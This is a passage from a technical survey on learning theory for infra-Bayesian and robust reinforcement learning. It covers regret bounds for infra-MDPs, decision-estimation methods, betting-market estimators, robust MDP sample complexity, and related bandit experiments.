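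One reply was that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and a Bayesian could also ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's. If the earlier self could bind the later one, it would impose Bayes' rule when it had a single prior and the infra-Bayesian update when it had a set. But an agent with a single prior can follow its earlier plan without counting what it would have earned on other branches, because that amount cancels when it compares actions. A critic can therefore accept Bayes' rule and still reject the constants that the infra-Bayesian update uses to count those earnings.

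Another reply argued from commitment, using a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but someone who heard about the game in advance might well pay for a device that forced them to hand over the $100. An agent that would buy such a device already wants its later self to give weight to the tails branch, and the update does this without the device.

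That argument doesn't apply to an agent that had no plan before the news, or to one whose later judgement is better. Kosoy's side of the discussion conceded the second exception, agreeing that an agent that has had more time to compute may have good reason to overrule its earlier judgement. The case for the update is strongest in the design of learning algorithms, because designers want a bound on total reward that holds from the first step, and an algorithm that dropped its plan partway through could lose that bound.

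## What regret bounds are proved for infra-MDPs?

An agent learning an infra-MDP starts with a class of candidates and doesn't know which one is true. It can learn this from experience, but it may never learn which distributions Nature will pick from the true candidate's credal sets.

Suppose several conservation groups pool their records because they don't know how well anti-poaching measures work. Under one infra-MDP, the measures hold the yearly risk of extinction at 0.06. Under another, the risk with the measures in place can be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.3. The groups need to find out which one they can rely on, since the two may call for different policies. If it is the second, they don't need to predict how the risk will vary, because the maximin policy already allows for the whole range.

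### Regret against the maximin value

Appel and Kosoy measure what an agent loses while it learns. Their setting has T rounds. In each round the agent takes an action a, sees an observation o, and computes from the two a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. Let f_M(a) be the worst expected reward over M(a). The regret of a learning algorithm π is then

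REG(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of { T · max_a f_M(a) − E[total reward] }

An environment θ is consistent with M if the observation that follows action a is always drawn from some member of M(a). As with a copolicy, the choice of member may depend on the whole history.

Suppose that under M, arm A wins with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and arm B wins with probability 0.5. The benchmark is 0.6 wins per round, or 600 wins in 1,000 rounds. An agent that always plays B has a regret of 100, and one that always plays A has a regret of 0. If A wins 80 per cent of the time, the agent that always plays A gets 800 wins, but the extra 200 do not lower its regret.

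An environment can be consistent with several hypotheses. If A wins 80 per cent of the time, the environment also fits a hypothesis under which A wins at least 75 per cent. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must earn nearly the highest benchmark among the hypotheses that are true of the environment. In this example, that benchmark is at least 0.75 per round.

Infra-MDPs fit this setting if the process runs in episodes of H steps, restarting after each one. Each episode is one round, the agent's action is the policy it follows during that episode, and the observation is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards.

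### Why the benchmark is not the best policy in hindsight

Work on learning against an opponent usually compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most against the opponent's actual moves. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that this standard is too demanding when the agent sees states and rewards but not the opponent's moves. Their proof constructs a game that works like a combination lock.

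The lock has a code of H bits, which stays the same in every episode. At each step there are two states and two actions, and the right action depends on the current state and the next bit of the code. The agent gets the high reward at the end only if it has taken the right action at every step. The opponent also relabels the two states at random in each episode, so the agent can't tell from the states it passes through whether it is still on the right path. Only the final reward is informative, and the agent has to find one code among 2^H. The best policy in hindsight knows the code, so the agent's regret over T episodes is at least of order

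min( √(2^H · T), T )

With 30 steps per episode there are about a billion codes, and regret grows in proportion to T until the number of episodes is on the order of a billion. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks information.

The maximin value is a weaker benchmark than what the best policy in hindsight earns. Against any opponent, the maximin policy earns at least the maximin value, and the best policy in hindsight earns at least as much as the maximin policy. In the lock game, the opponent could have changed the code in every episode, and then no agent could do better than guess, so the maximin value is barely more than an agent earns without the code. Appel and Kosoy cite this lower bound as their reason for using the maximin value.

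The weaker benchmark also makes a regret bound less informative, because an agent with almost no regret may still have missed a large reward that a simple policy would have collected.

### A fast algorithm with a slower rate

Tian and colleagues also gave an algorithm, V-ol, with sublinear regret against the maximin value, so its average regret per episode goes to zero. An infra-MDP is the kind of game they study if the opponent's move is a list that names one distribution from T(s, a) for each action a. Their bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has, which matters because there may be a huge number of such lists.

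Since the agent can't see the opponent's moves, it can't learn how the next state depends on both players, however many episodes it plays. V-ol doesn't try. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each step and state, of a type designed for opponents who may change their behaviour. The agent keeps a value estimate V for each state and step, and a running loss for each action. After taking action a, receiving reward r and moving to state s′, it updates the estimate by

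V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α ( r + V(s′) + β )

where α is a learning rate, β is a bonus that shrinks as the agent visits the state more often, and V(s′) is the estimate for the next step. The agent then charges action a with a loss of H − r − V(s′), divided by roughly the probability with which it chose a. This division makes up for the fact that it tries some actions rarely. Actions with smaller running losses become exponentially more likely.

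The learning rate decides how quickly the agent forgets. Tian and colleagues set it with a parameter G, where a larger G gives recent episodes more weight, and prove that the regret is at most of order

√(G H⁵ S A T) + H T / G + H² S

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. An earlier version of the algorithm, meant for training both players together, corresponds to G = 1. The middle term then grows in proportion to T, and the bound is useless. Choosing G to balance the first two terms gives, once T is at least H³SA,

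H² (S A T²)^(1/3)

Each step takes little computation, and the agent stores only about HSA numbers. But regret of order T^(2/3) is worse than the √T that learners achieve in ordinary MDPs. Tian and colleagues explain part of the difference. In an ordinary MDP, the optimistic estimate V falls toward the true optimal value. Against a weak opponent, V may stay well above the maximin value, because the agent is earning more than that. Their proof bounds the gap between V and the agent's actual reward, so unlike the regret bound alone, it also shows that the agent benefits from a weak opponent.

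### Turning estimates into decisions

Appel and Kosoy use a different method to improve the rate to √T. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses with a single distribution per action. The idea is that a good action should either earn close to the benchmark or produce evidence against the hypotheses that imply such a high benchmark.

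To measure evidence, Appel and Kosoy need a distance between a prediction and a set. They start from the Hellinger distance between two distributions,

D²(μ, ν) = ½ Σ_o ( √μ(o) − √ν(o) )²

and extend it to two sets Ψ and Φ by

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)

This distance is asymmetric. It is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ, even if Φ is much larger. Suppose a hypothesis allows an extinction risk from 0.08 to 0.2. A prediction of 0.1 is at distance zero from it, since Nature could produce that risk. A prediction of 0.3 has a squared distance of about 0.0067. The agent has no reason to reject a hypothesis merely because it also allows other possibilities.

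Let M̂ be the agent's current estimate of how the world responds to each action. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

dec_ε(M̂) = min over p of max over μ of E[ max f_M − f_M̂(a) ], subject to E[ D²( M̂(a) → M(a) ) ] ≤ ε²

The agent chooses p, a probability distribution over its actions, and an imagined critic chooses μ, which assigns weights to hypotheses M. Both expectations use p and μ. The critic looks for a hypothesis whose benchmark is far above what the agent expects to earn, but which the agent's actions wouldn't reveal. The coefficient is called "fuzzy" because the weights may add up to less than 1. The critic can therefore use a hypothesis with an expected squared distance of 2ε², but only with a weight of at most ½, so at most half of its regret counts.

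Suppose a known arm wins half the time and the agent's estimate for a second arm is also 0.5. Under one hypothesis, the second arm wins at least 90 per cent of the time. If the agent plays only the known arm, it never tests this hypothesis, and the critic can give it full weight, which leaves a regret of 0.4. If the agent plays the second arm, the squared distance is about 0.106. With ε = 0.1, the critic can give the hypothesis a weight of only about 0.095, which leaves a regret of 0.038. Both arms earn the same according to the estimate, so the agent should play the one that tests the hypothesis.

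Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats three steps. It gets an estimate M̂ from a separate estimator, draws an action from the p that attains the minimum above, and drops every hypothesis from which the estimates have strayed too far in total. Two properties of the estimator determine how well this works. Its inaccuracy β bounds the sum over all rounds of the expected squared distance from the estimates to a true hypothesis. Its optimism α bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward. Each bound may fail with probability δ. Theorem 1 states that, with ε = √(β/T),

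REG ≤ 2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ

where dec_ε is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate.

The proof splits each round's regret into two gaps, from the benchmark to the estimated reward and from the estimated reward to the true reward. Over all rounds, the second gaps sum to at most α. The first gap is at most dec_ε if the round's squared distance is within ε². If the squared distance is larger, the critic reduces the hypothesis's weight in proportion, so the gap is at most dec_ε times the squared distance divided by ε². The squared distances sum to at most β = Tε², so the first gaps sum to at most 2T · dec_ε. The last term of the regret bound covers the chance that one of the estimator's bounds fails.

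If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows only logarithmically, the first term is of order √T. Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse, that no algorithm has regret of order T^q for any q below 1 if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for instance, the best possible regret is between about √T and T^(3/4).

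### An estimator built as a betting market

For a finite class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy construct the estimator as a market in which imaginary bettors trade on the next observation. Each hypothesis has a bettor who holds a share of the total wealth. The market's odds are the agent's estimate. The estimator sets these odds close to the hypotheses of the wealthy bettors, and chooses them so that the total wealth stays the same whatever the next observation is.

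When the odds lie inside a bettor's credal set, the bettor doesn't bet. Otherwise, let ν be the member of the set nearest to the odds μ. After observation o, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

√( ν(o) / μ(o) ) + D²(μ, ν)

Consider again the hypothesis that the risk is between 0.08 and 0.2, and suppose the market odds imply a risk of 0.3. The bettor's wealth falls by about 18 per cent if the tigers die out and rises by about 7.6 per cent if they survive. On average, the bettor breaks even if the true risk is 0.3, gains about 2.5 per cent if it is 0.2, and gains more if it is lower than 0.2.

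A bettor with a true hypothesis therefore grows richer whenever the odds conflict with that hypothesis, but it can never own more than the whole market. With N hypotheses, each bettor starts with a share of 1/(2N), and the inaccuracy β is at most ln(2N/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12, regardless of the number of rounds. Ordinary Bayesian updating has a similar bound.

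An estimate that is accurate in this sense can still lead the agent to choose the wrong arm. Suppose that under a true hypothesis an arm returns at least 0.7, and that the arm always returns 0.8 while the estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate lies inside the hypothesis's set, so its distance from the set is zero and the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to bet on. Yet the agent expects 0.1 too much in every round, and may keep choosing this arm over one that returns 0.85. This can't happen with ordinary hypotheses, because an accurate estimate must then be close to the true distribution.

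Appel and Kosoy solve the problem by adding a pessimistic bettor, who starts with nearly half the wealth and always bets that the reward will fall short of the estimate. Its wealth changes by the factor

1 + κ ( estimated reward − actual reward )

where κ = √(ln 2 / T) when there are more than a few rounds. With 10,000 rounds, an arm that kept falling short by 0.1 would double this bettor's wealth in about 830 rounds. It would then own the entire market, so the odds must come down before that. In general, the optimism α is at most of order √T. The market needs no bettor on the other side, because underestimating the reward doesn't add to this part of the regret.

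### From infra-MDPs to half-spaces

The coefficient and the estimator both need changes for infra-MDPs. Appel and Kosoy allow a separate credal set for each step h, state s and action a, and each set contains joint distributions over the reward and the next state. They measure the estimate's error by adding up the squared distances of its one-step predictions along an episode. With this measure, Theorem 4 gives

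dec_ε ≤ 2 √( 2(HSA + 1) ) · ε

The proof bounds a related coefficient by 2(HSA + 1)/γ for every γ > 0, where γ converts units of information into units of regret. It then minimises 2(HSA + 1)/γ + γε² over γ, and the minimum is proportional to ε. If it were proportional to √ε, the same argument would give regret of order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

The estimator is a harder problem, because there are infinitely many infra-MDPs, and describing their credal sets can take infinitely many numbers. Appel and Kosoy therefore move to a much smaller class, the partial half-space models. For each step and state, such a model names one recommended action, a function g from next states to numbers between 0 and 1, and a constant c. It makes a single claim, that the recommended action leads to a reward r and a next state s′ with

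E[ r + g(s′) ] ≥ c

The distributions that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the part of the space on one side of a flat boundary. After any other action, the model allows every distribution.

Every infra-MDP in the class can be replaced by a partial half-space model, and the robust Bellman equation suggests how to find one. In state s, the recommended action is the maximin action, c is the maximin value of s, and g(s′) is the maximin value of s′ at the next step. Any environment consistent with the infra-MDP then satisfies the inequality, so the half-space model is true whenever the infra-MDP is. Backward induction from the last step shows that an agent that follows the recommendations is guaranteed the value c at each step. The two models therefore have the same benchmark, and low regret on the simpler half-space model implies low regret on the infra-MDP.

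The agent therefore has little to learn. In the tiger model, it only needs to know how much the group can guarantee by managing the population each year, and doesn't have to discover that the risk without management lies between 0.08 and 0.2.

Appel and Kosoy build a second market for these models. It has bettors for individual half-spaces at each step, state and action, others who bet on how often the agent will reach a state, and a pessimistic bettor. Its inaccuracy is of order HS² and its optimism of order H√T, up to logarithms. The factor S² arises because there are S states at each step, and g assigns a number to each of S next states. Theorem 1 then gives regret of order

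T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H √(S³ A T)

which is their Corollary 3, again up to logarithms.

The result holds for infra-MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the state and the process restarts after H steps. Nature must also have at least one permitted way of behaving, which it need not follow, that keeps the expected remaining reward at or below 1 whatever the agent does and wherever it is in the episode. The class contains every infra-MDP that meets these conditions, including ordinary MDPs, so if the world is an ordinary MDP, the agent's reward approaches the true optimum.

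The corollary requires restarts, so it doesn't apply to the conservation group in the tiger model, which can't restart after an extinction. Without restarts, no algorithm can have low regret on every infra-MDP. Suppose that under one hypothesis the first action ruins everything forever and the second is safe, and that under another hypothesis the roles are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true has to try one of the actions, and under at least one hypothesis it has at least a 50% chance of losing everything. A bound for a process that never restarts has to exclude such traps from the class or allow for the loss they cause.

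The algorithm is also impractical, because in each episode it has to solve a minimax problem over all policies and a huge class of hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy have no efficient way to do this. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T with a polynomial factor in H, S and A. Xie and colleagues gave such an algorithm in 2020, but it has to observe the opponent's moves.

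### Which bound is better?

Tian and colleagues let each step pay up to 1, so an episode can pay up to H. To compare the two bounds, we can divide their rewards by H, which satisfies Appel and Kosoy's condition and turns the older bound into H(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound H√(S³AT) is smaller once

T > S⁷ A

With 10 states and 5 actions, this takes 50 million episodes. The table gives the average regret per episode under each bound for this case, with H = 10. An average above 1 is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 per episode.

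| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.79 | 2.24 |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 50 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.037 | 0.022 |

With 20 states, the crossing point moves to 6.4 billion episodes. The newer bound improves how regret depends on T, and the method covers many problems other than infra-MDPs. But for most numbers of episodes that an agent could realistically play, the older algorithm has the better guarantee and is also fast enough to run. These are upper bounds, so either algorithm may do better than its bound in practice.

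### Bandits with credal sets

The first regret bounds in this line of work were for problems without states. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes and measures regret against the value of the game between the agent and Nature. Kosoy proves an upper bound for hypotheses that resemble those of linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm. The bound grows as √T and as the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy's general method reduces the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear, as in ordinary linear bandits. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows when a hypothesis's constraints meet the edge of the space of distributions at a shallow angle.

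None of this work dealt with computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for one case. In its model, arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that tie the average outcome to the arm. Nature may choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. The true equations define a flat subspace, and the learner represents what it knows about this subspace by an ellipsoid, which it enlarges when it sees something new. The learner may never learn the whole subspace, because Nature may leave some directions unused, but unused directions don't affect its reward.

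A simple version of the learner picks the arm with the best worst case over the ellipsoid, plays it for a block of n rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, so only about log n blocks can cause one. The regret in such a block may be as high as n, while in every other block it is about 1/√n per round because of noise in the average. Total regret over T rounds is therefore about n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3).

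The better version doesn't fix the length of a block in advance. It scores each arm by

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ]

where the penalty p grows as y moves away from what the learner has seen so far. The learner leaves an arm as soon as the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold, which happens quickly if the outcomes are very surprising. Each block then costs about λ and each round about 1/λ, so the regret is about λ log T + T/λ, and λ = √T gives √T up to logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak had proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and they credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

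Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of probability distributions over a finite set), or the ball of arms with a general polytope, is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Then even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm efficiently, unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. So although planning in a finite infra-MDP is easy with the robust Bellman equation, that alone doesn't guarantee an efficient learner. They list finding efficient algorithms for Appel and Kosoy's setting as an open problem.

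### Experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it in 2026. The test problems have no states for the agent to move between, so the results concern bandits, not infra-MDPs. As a check, they gave the agent a belief with a single distribution, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

In one test, the first arm wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average win rate of at least 0.4. It beats Bayesian agents in the worst case, but each of those agents was certain of a single pair of extreme probabilities, one for each arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also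 have chosen the second arm.

In the main experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One wins with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but it puts safe and risky worlds into one set and plans for the worse of the two. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents. One always takes the action that looks best, and the other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it. They measured regret against a policy chosen with full knowledge of the world.

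| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 0.075 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 0.645 |
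| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, and much worse than both when nearly all worlds are safe. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. With those numbers, the better arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10q for a Bayesian agent that assigns probability q to the risky world, so a greedy agent that has identified the better arm avoids it whenever q is above 0.04. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has an advantage only over Bayesian agents whose prior gives the risky world very little probability. A uniform prior over safe and risky worlds would have made them just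 as cautious.

Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly. In safe worlds, its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm at a loss of 0.4 each. This regret is measured against the better arm, not the maximin value. If "safe or risky" is one hypothesis whose credal set contains both possibilities, the maximin value is 0.3 per pull, and an agent that always plays the worse arm has no regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense. If "safe" and "risky" are separate hypotheses, the benchmark in a safe world is 0.7, and the same agent has linear regret there. To avoid that, it would have to pull the better arm often enough to tell the two hypotheses apart, and in a risky world each of those pulls has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

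## Does robust reinforcement learning have matching regret results?

A finite infra-MDP is a robust MDP, so the bounds of Tian and colleagues and of Appel and Kosoy are theorems about robust MDPs. But most of the theory of robust reinforcement learning is about a different problem. It assumes that the uncertainty sets are balls of known shape and radius, and that the data come from the MDP at their centre, called the nominal MDP. An agent that learns an infra-MDP doesn't know the sets, and its data come from whatever transitions Nature chooses.

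### Data from a simulator or a record

In the easiest case, the agent can query a simulator for a random next state after any state and action. The nominal probabilities and the radius determine the ball, so the agent can estimate the nominal MDP by counting and then solve the robust Bellman equation for the estimate. Researchers measure success by sample complexity, the number of samples the agent needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best.

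Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, compare the rates for (s,a)-rectangular balls in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. For discounted problems with per-step rewards between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues (2023) proved matching upper and lower bounds of order

min(L, 1/ρ) · L² S A / ε²

up to logarithms, where ρ is the radius and L = 1/(1 − γ). With L = 100, an agent needs about ten times fewer samples at ρ = 0.1 than for an ordinary MDP. A larger ball makes learning easier because Nature can move probability ρ to the worst state from anywhere, which keeps the other states from being much better than the worst one. If D_n is the largest difference between two states' values with n steps left, then

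D_n ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ) D_{n−1}

and so D_n never exceeds 1/ρ. Errors in the estimated probabilities matter less when the states' values are close together.

An agent learning from a fixed record of past transitions can't collect the samples it lacks. For episodes of H steps, Blanchet and colleagues (2023) give a bound of order C H⁴ S² A / ε² on the number of samples needed. C grows as the record contains less data about the states that matter in the worst case.

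### Trial and error in the nominal MDP

An agent may also have to collect its own data by running T episodes in the nominal MDP. Lu and colleagues measure its robust regret,

Σ_k [ V*(s₁) − V^{π_k}(s₁) ]

where V^π is the worst-case value of policy π over the ball, V* is the best such value, and π_k is the policy in episode k. The reward that the agent collects doesn't appear in this formula. Appel and Kosoy subtract that reward from the maximin value instead. The nominal MDP belongs to the ball, so the agent's expected reward there is at least V^{π_k}(s₁), and the robust regret is at least as large as the regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense.

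In an example from Lu and colleagues, robust regret grows linearly because the agent never sees a state that matters in the worst case. The numbers here are illustrative. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. The nominal MDP never leaves this state. In a bad state, which gives a reward of 0, one action returns to the good state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and it can only guess because it never visits the bad state in training. With ρ = 0.2, Nature can move the agent from the good state to the bad state with probability 0.2. The worst-case value of an episode is then 2.58 if the agent would take the better action in the bad state and 2.50 if it would take the worse one. In at least one of the two possible MDPs, the agent's robust regret therefore grows by at least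 0.04 per episode forever. A longer version of the example gives a lower bound of order ρHT.

Meanwhile the agent earns 3 in every episode, which is more than the maximin value, so it has no regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense. If Nature started to use the bad state, the agent would see what each action does there. In general, under their definition, a state adds no regret while Nature avoids it, and the agent gets data about it when Nature uses it. Their bound therefore holds without assumptions about which states the agent can reach in training. Robust regret is the better measure for an agent that must later work somewhere else, but it gives little information about how much reward the agent loses during training, since the agent never meets the worst case while it trains.

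Even if every state has positive probability in the nominal MDP, the agent may need exponentially many episodes to learn about the bad state. This happens when the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^−H. Dong and colleagues (2022) claimed robust regret of order √T when every state can follow every other, but Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses a lemma and that the bound is invalid.

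They locate the difficulty in the formula for the worst expected value over a total variation ball:

max over η of { η − E_P[ (η − V)₊ ] − ρ (η − min V)₊ }

Here P is the nominal distribution, (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and min V is the value of the worst state. The agent can estimate the expectation from nominal data, but it may have no data about the worst state, to which Nature moves probability. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that the worst state has value 0. This holds, for example, if there is a failure state with zero reward that the agent can't leave. In the tiger model, extinction is such a state if the reward is 1 minus the loss. Under this assumption, the total variation ball gives the same value as 1 − ρ times the worst case over a different set, in which no next state is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in the nominal MDP, so Nature can't reach states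 that have probability 0 under the nominal distribution.

Under this assumption, their algorithm estimates the nominal probabilities, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and follows the policy that the robust Bellman equation then recommends. Its robust regret is of order

√( min(H, 1/ρ) · H² S A T )

up to logarithms. At ρ = 0 this is the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. They apply the method to a warehouse that learns from past demand and has to cope with a shift in demand. An emergency state, reached when the backlog is too large, plays the role of the failure state.

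The cost of rare states can be stated more finely. Suppose that the agent reaches a state with probability p in the nominal MDP and p̃ in the worst case. After T episodes it has visited the state about pT times, so it can't detect differences between actions that are smaller than about 1/√(pT). Each such mistake costs it p̃ times the difference per episode. Its robust regret is therefore of order

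(p̃ / √p) · √T

once T is well above 1/p. *ORVIT* (2025) proves a lower bound with this factor, and *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) bases one on the same comparison of visits. If p̃ is 0.1, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the bound about 32 times.

These rates grow with the number of states, which is a problem for an agent that sees camera images, for example. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, let the agent choose its value estimates from a class of functions, such as neural networks. Their regret bound is sublinear and depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension of the class rather than S and A. Roughly, this dimension counts how many times in a row new experience can expose an error in the value estimates that earlier experience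 didn't. They also assume that Nature can't move the agent to next states that are impossible in the nominal MDP. Relative-entropy and chi-squared balls satisfy this because a distribution that gives such a state any probability is infinitely far from the centre.

### Learning which transitions are adversarial

The closest precursor of the infra-MDP bounds is *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013), in which the agent is given a set U(s, a) of distributions for every state and action. Some pairs are adversarial: Nature may pick any member of U(s, a) at each visit and base its choice on the whole history. The other pairs are ordinary and have one fixed distribution. The agent doesn't know which pairs are adversarial or what the ordinary pairs' distributions are, and it sees only the next state, not Nature's choice. The owner of the machine in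 the earlier examples would be in this position if they knew that the breakdown risk is between 0.05 and 0.23, but not whether it is fixed or can change every week.

In infra-Bayesian terms, each hypothesis is an infra-MDP in which T(s, a) is either U(s, a) or a single distribution. The benchmark is also the same, because Lim and colleagues compare the agent's actual reward with the value of the minimax policy that knows which state-action pairs are adversarial and the transition distributions of the others.

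They first show that an agent can't treat every pair as ordinary. Suppose it chooses among three actions. The first leads to an average reward of 0.18 per step. The second leads to a state X, from which Nature can send the agent either to a region that pays 0.25 or to a state Y. The third leads directly to Y, from which Nature can send it either to a region that pays 0.25 or to one that pays 0.01. In a first phase, the agent spends equal time on the second and third actions, and Nature's choices let it earn 0.25 from both. A second phase lasts as long as the agent spent on each of those two actions. In this phase, Nature sends the agent from X to Y and from Y to the region that pays 0.01.

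The agent keeps choosing the second action throughout this phase. By the end, it has seen Y lead to 0.25 half the time and to 0.01 half the time, so it values Y at 0.13. It has seen X lead to 0.25 half the time and to Y half the time, so it values X at (0.25 + 0.13)/2 = 0.19. That is still above 0.18, although the agent has been earning 0.01. Its average over both phases is 0.17, so its regret grows in proportion to time. The error comes from combining averages from different periods. X led to Y only when Y was bad, and an agent that assumes fixed probabilities can't represent that link.

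The algorithm of Lim and colleagues adds a test to UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm for ordinary MDPs. It begins by treating every pair as ordinary. After each of the n visits to a pair, it compares the value it predicted for the next state with the value V(s′) of the state it reached. It declares the pair adversarial if

Σ_j ( predicted value − V(s′_j) ) > 5H √( n S log(4SAHτ²/δ) )

where τ is the number of steps so far and δ is the permitted probability of error. From then on, it plans for the worst member of U(s, a). An ordinary pair almost never fails the test, because its random errors grow only like √n. An adversarial pair may pass forever, but only if its outcomes aren't much worse than the agent expected, and in that case the agent has no need to protect itself.

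In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one reviewer asked whether Nature could behave well until the threshold was too high to cross and then do unlimited damage. Lim and colleagues replied that the total shortfall can grow in proportion to n, while the threshold grows only in proportion to √n. The test therefore eventually detects any steady shortfall, and the damage before then is of order √n.

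Their regret bound is

S √( H³ A T )

up to logarithms, which is what UCRL2 achieves when every pair is ordinary. If each step pays at most 1, Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes H² √(S³AT), which is larger by a factor of √(HS), or 10 when there are 10 states and 10 steps. So an agent that knows the possible sets in advance has a better guarantee, and it needs only counts and the robust Bellman recursion to obtain it.

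A second version of the algorithm doesn't need restarts. Over τ steps, its total regret against the best guaranteed long-run average reward is of order S·B·√(Aτ), where B measures how much the starting state can matter under an optimal minimax policy. Lim and colleagues assume that, whatever Nature does, the agent can get from any state to any other, and that a stationary policy's long-run average reward doesn't depend on where it starts. These assumptions rule out the traps that make learning without restarts impossible in general. In a simulation of the three-action example, this algorithm earned more than the minimax policy because it also benefited from the favorable phase, while UCRL2 earned less than the minimax policy.

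Another reviewer called the setting contrived because the agent knows the uncertainty sets but not the ordinary probabilities, and suggested that in a natural problem the sets would be unknown too. Lim and colleagues answered that handling unknown sets was one of their ultimate goals. Their paper mentions preliminary results for nested sets, where the agent must learn the size of the true set. The journal version, which has the same title (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2016), describes an algorithm that adapts its protection without knowing the true uncertainty model. *Practicable Robust MDPs* (Xu, 2018) still listed learning the uncertainty among the issues to address before robust MDPs could succeed in practice.

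### Hindsight and visible opponents

Research on adversarial MDPs also lets transitions change during learning, but it usually keeps the hindsight benchmark that made the lock game so hard. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) cite a regret rate of √((SA)^H T) from Wang and colleagues (2026). This rate is the best possible when every transition can change between episodes and the best policy may use the history. With 10 states (S), 5 actions (A) and 10 steps (H), (SA)^H is about 10^17. They also cite Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2013), who showed that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard even for an agent that sees all the transition probabilities and losses after each episode.

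Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the exponent depends on how many steps are adversarial. If transitions can change at only Λ known steps of the episode, they prove regret of order

H √( S^{2Λ+1} A^{Λ+1} T )

With one such step and the numbers above, the factor under the root is 25,000 times T. For each possible outcome of the adversarial steps, their method splits the probability of reaching a later state into two factors. The first depends on the agent's policy and the stable transitions, so it is the same in every episode, and the agent can optimise it. The second is the probability that the adversary permits that outcome in the current episode. The agent treats it as part of a loss that changes from episode to episode, which existing algorithms can handle. If the agent doesn't know which steps are adversarial, the regret grows as T^(2/3).

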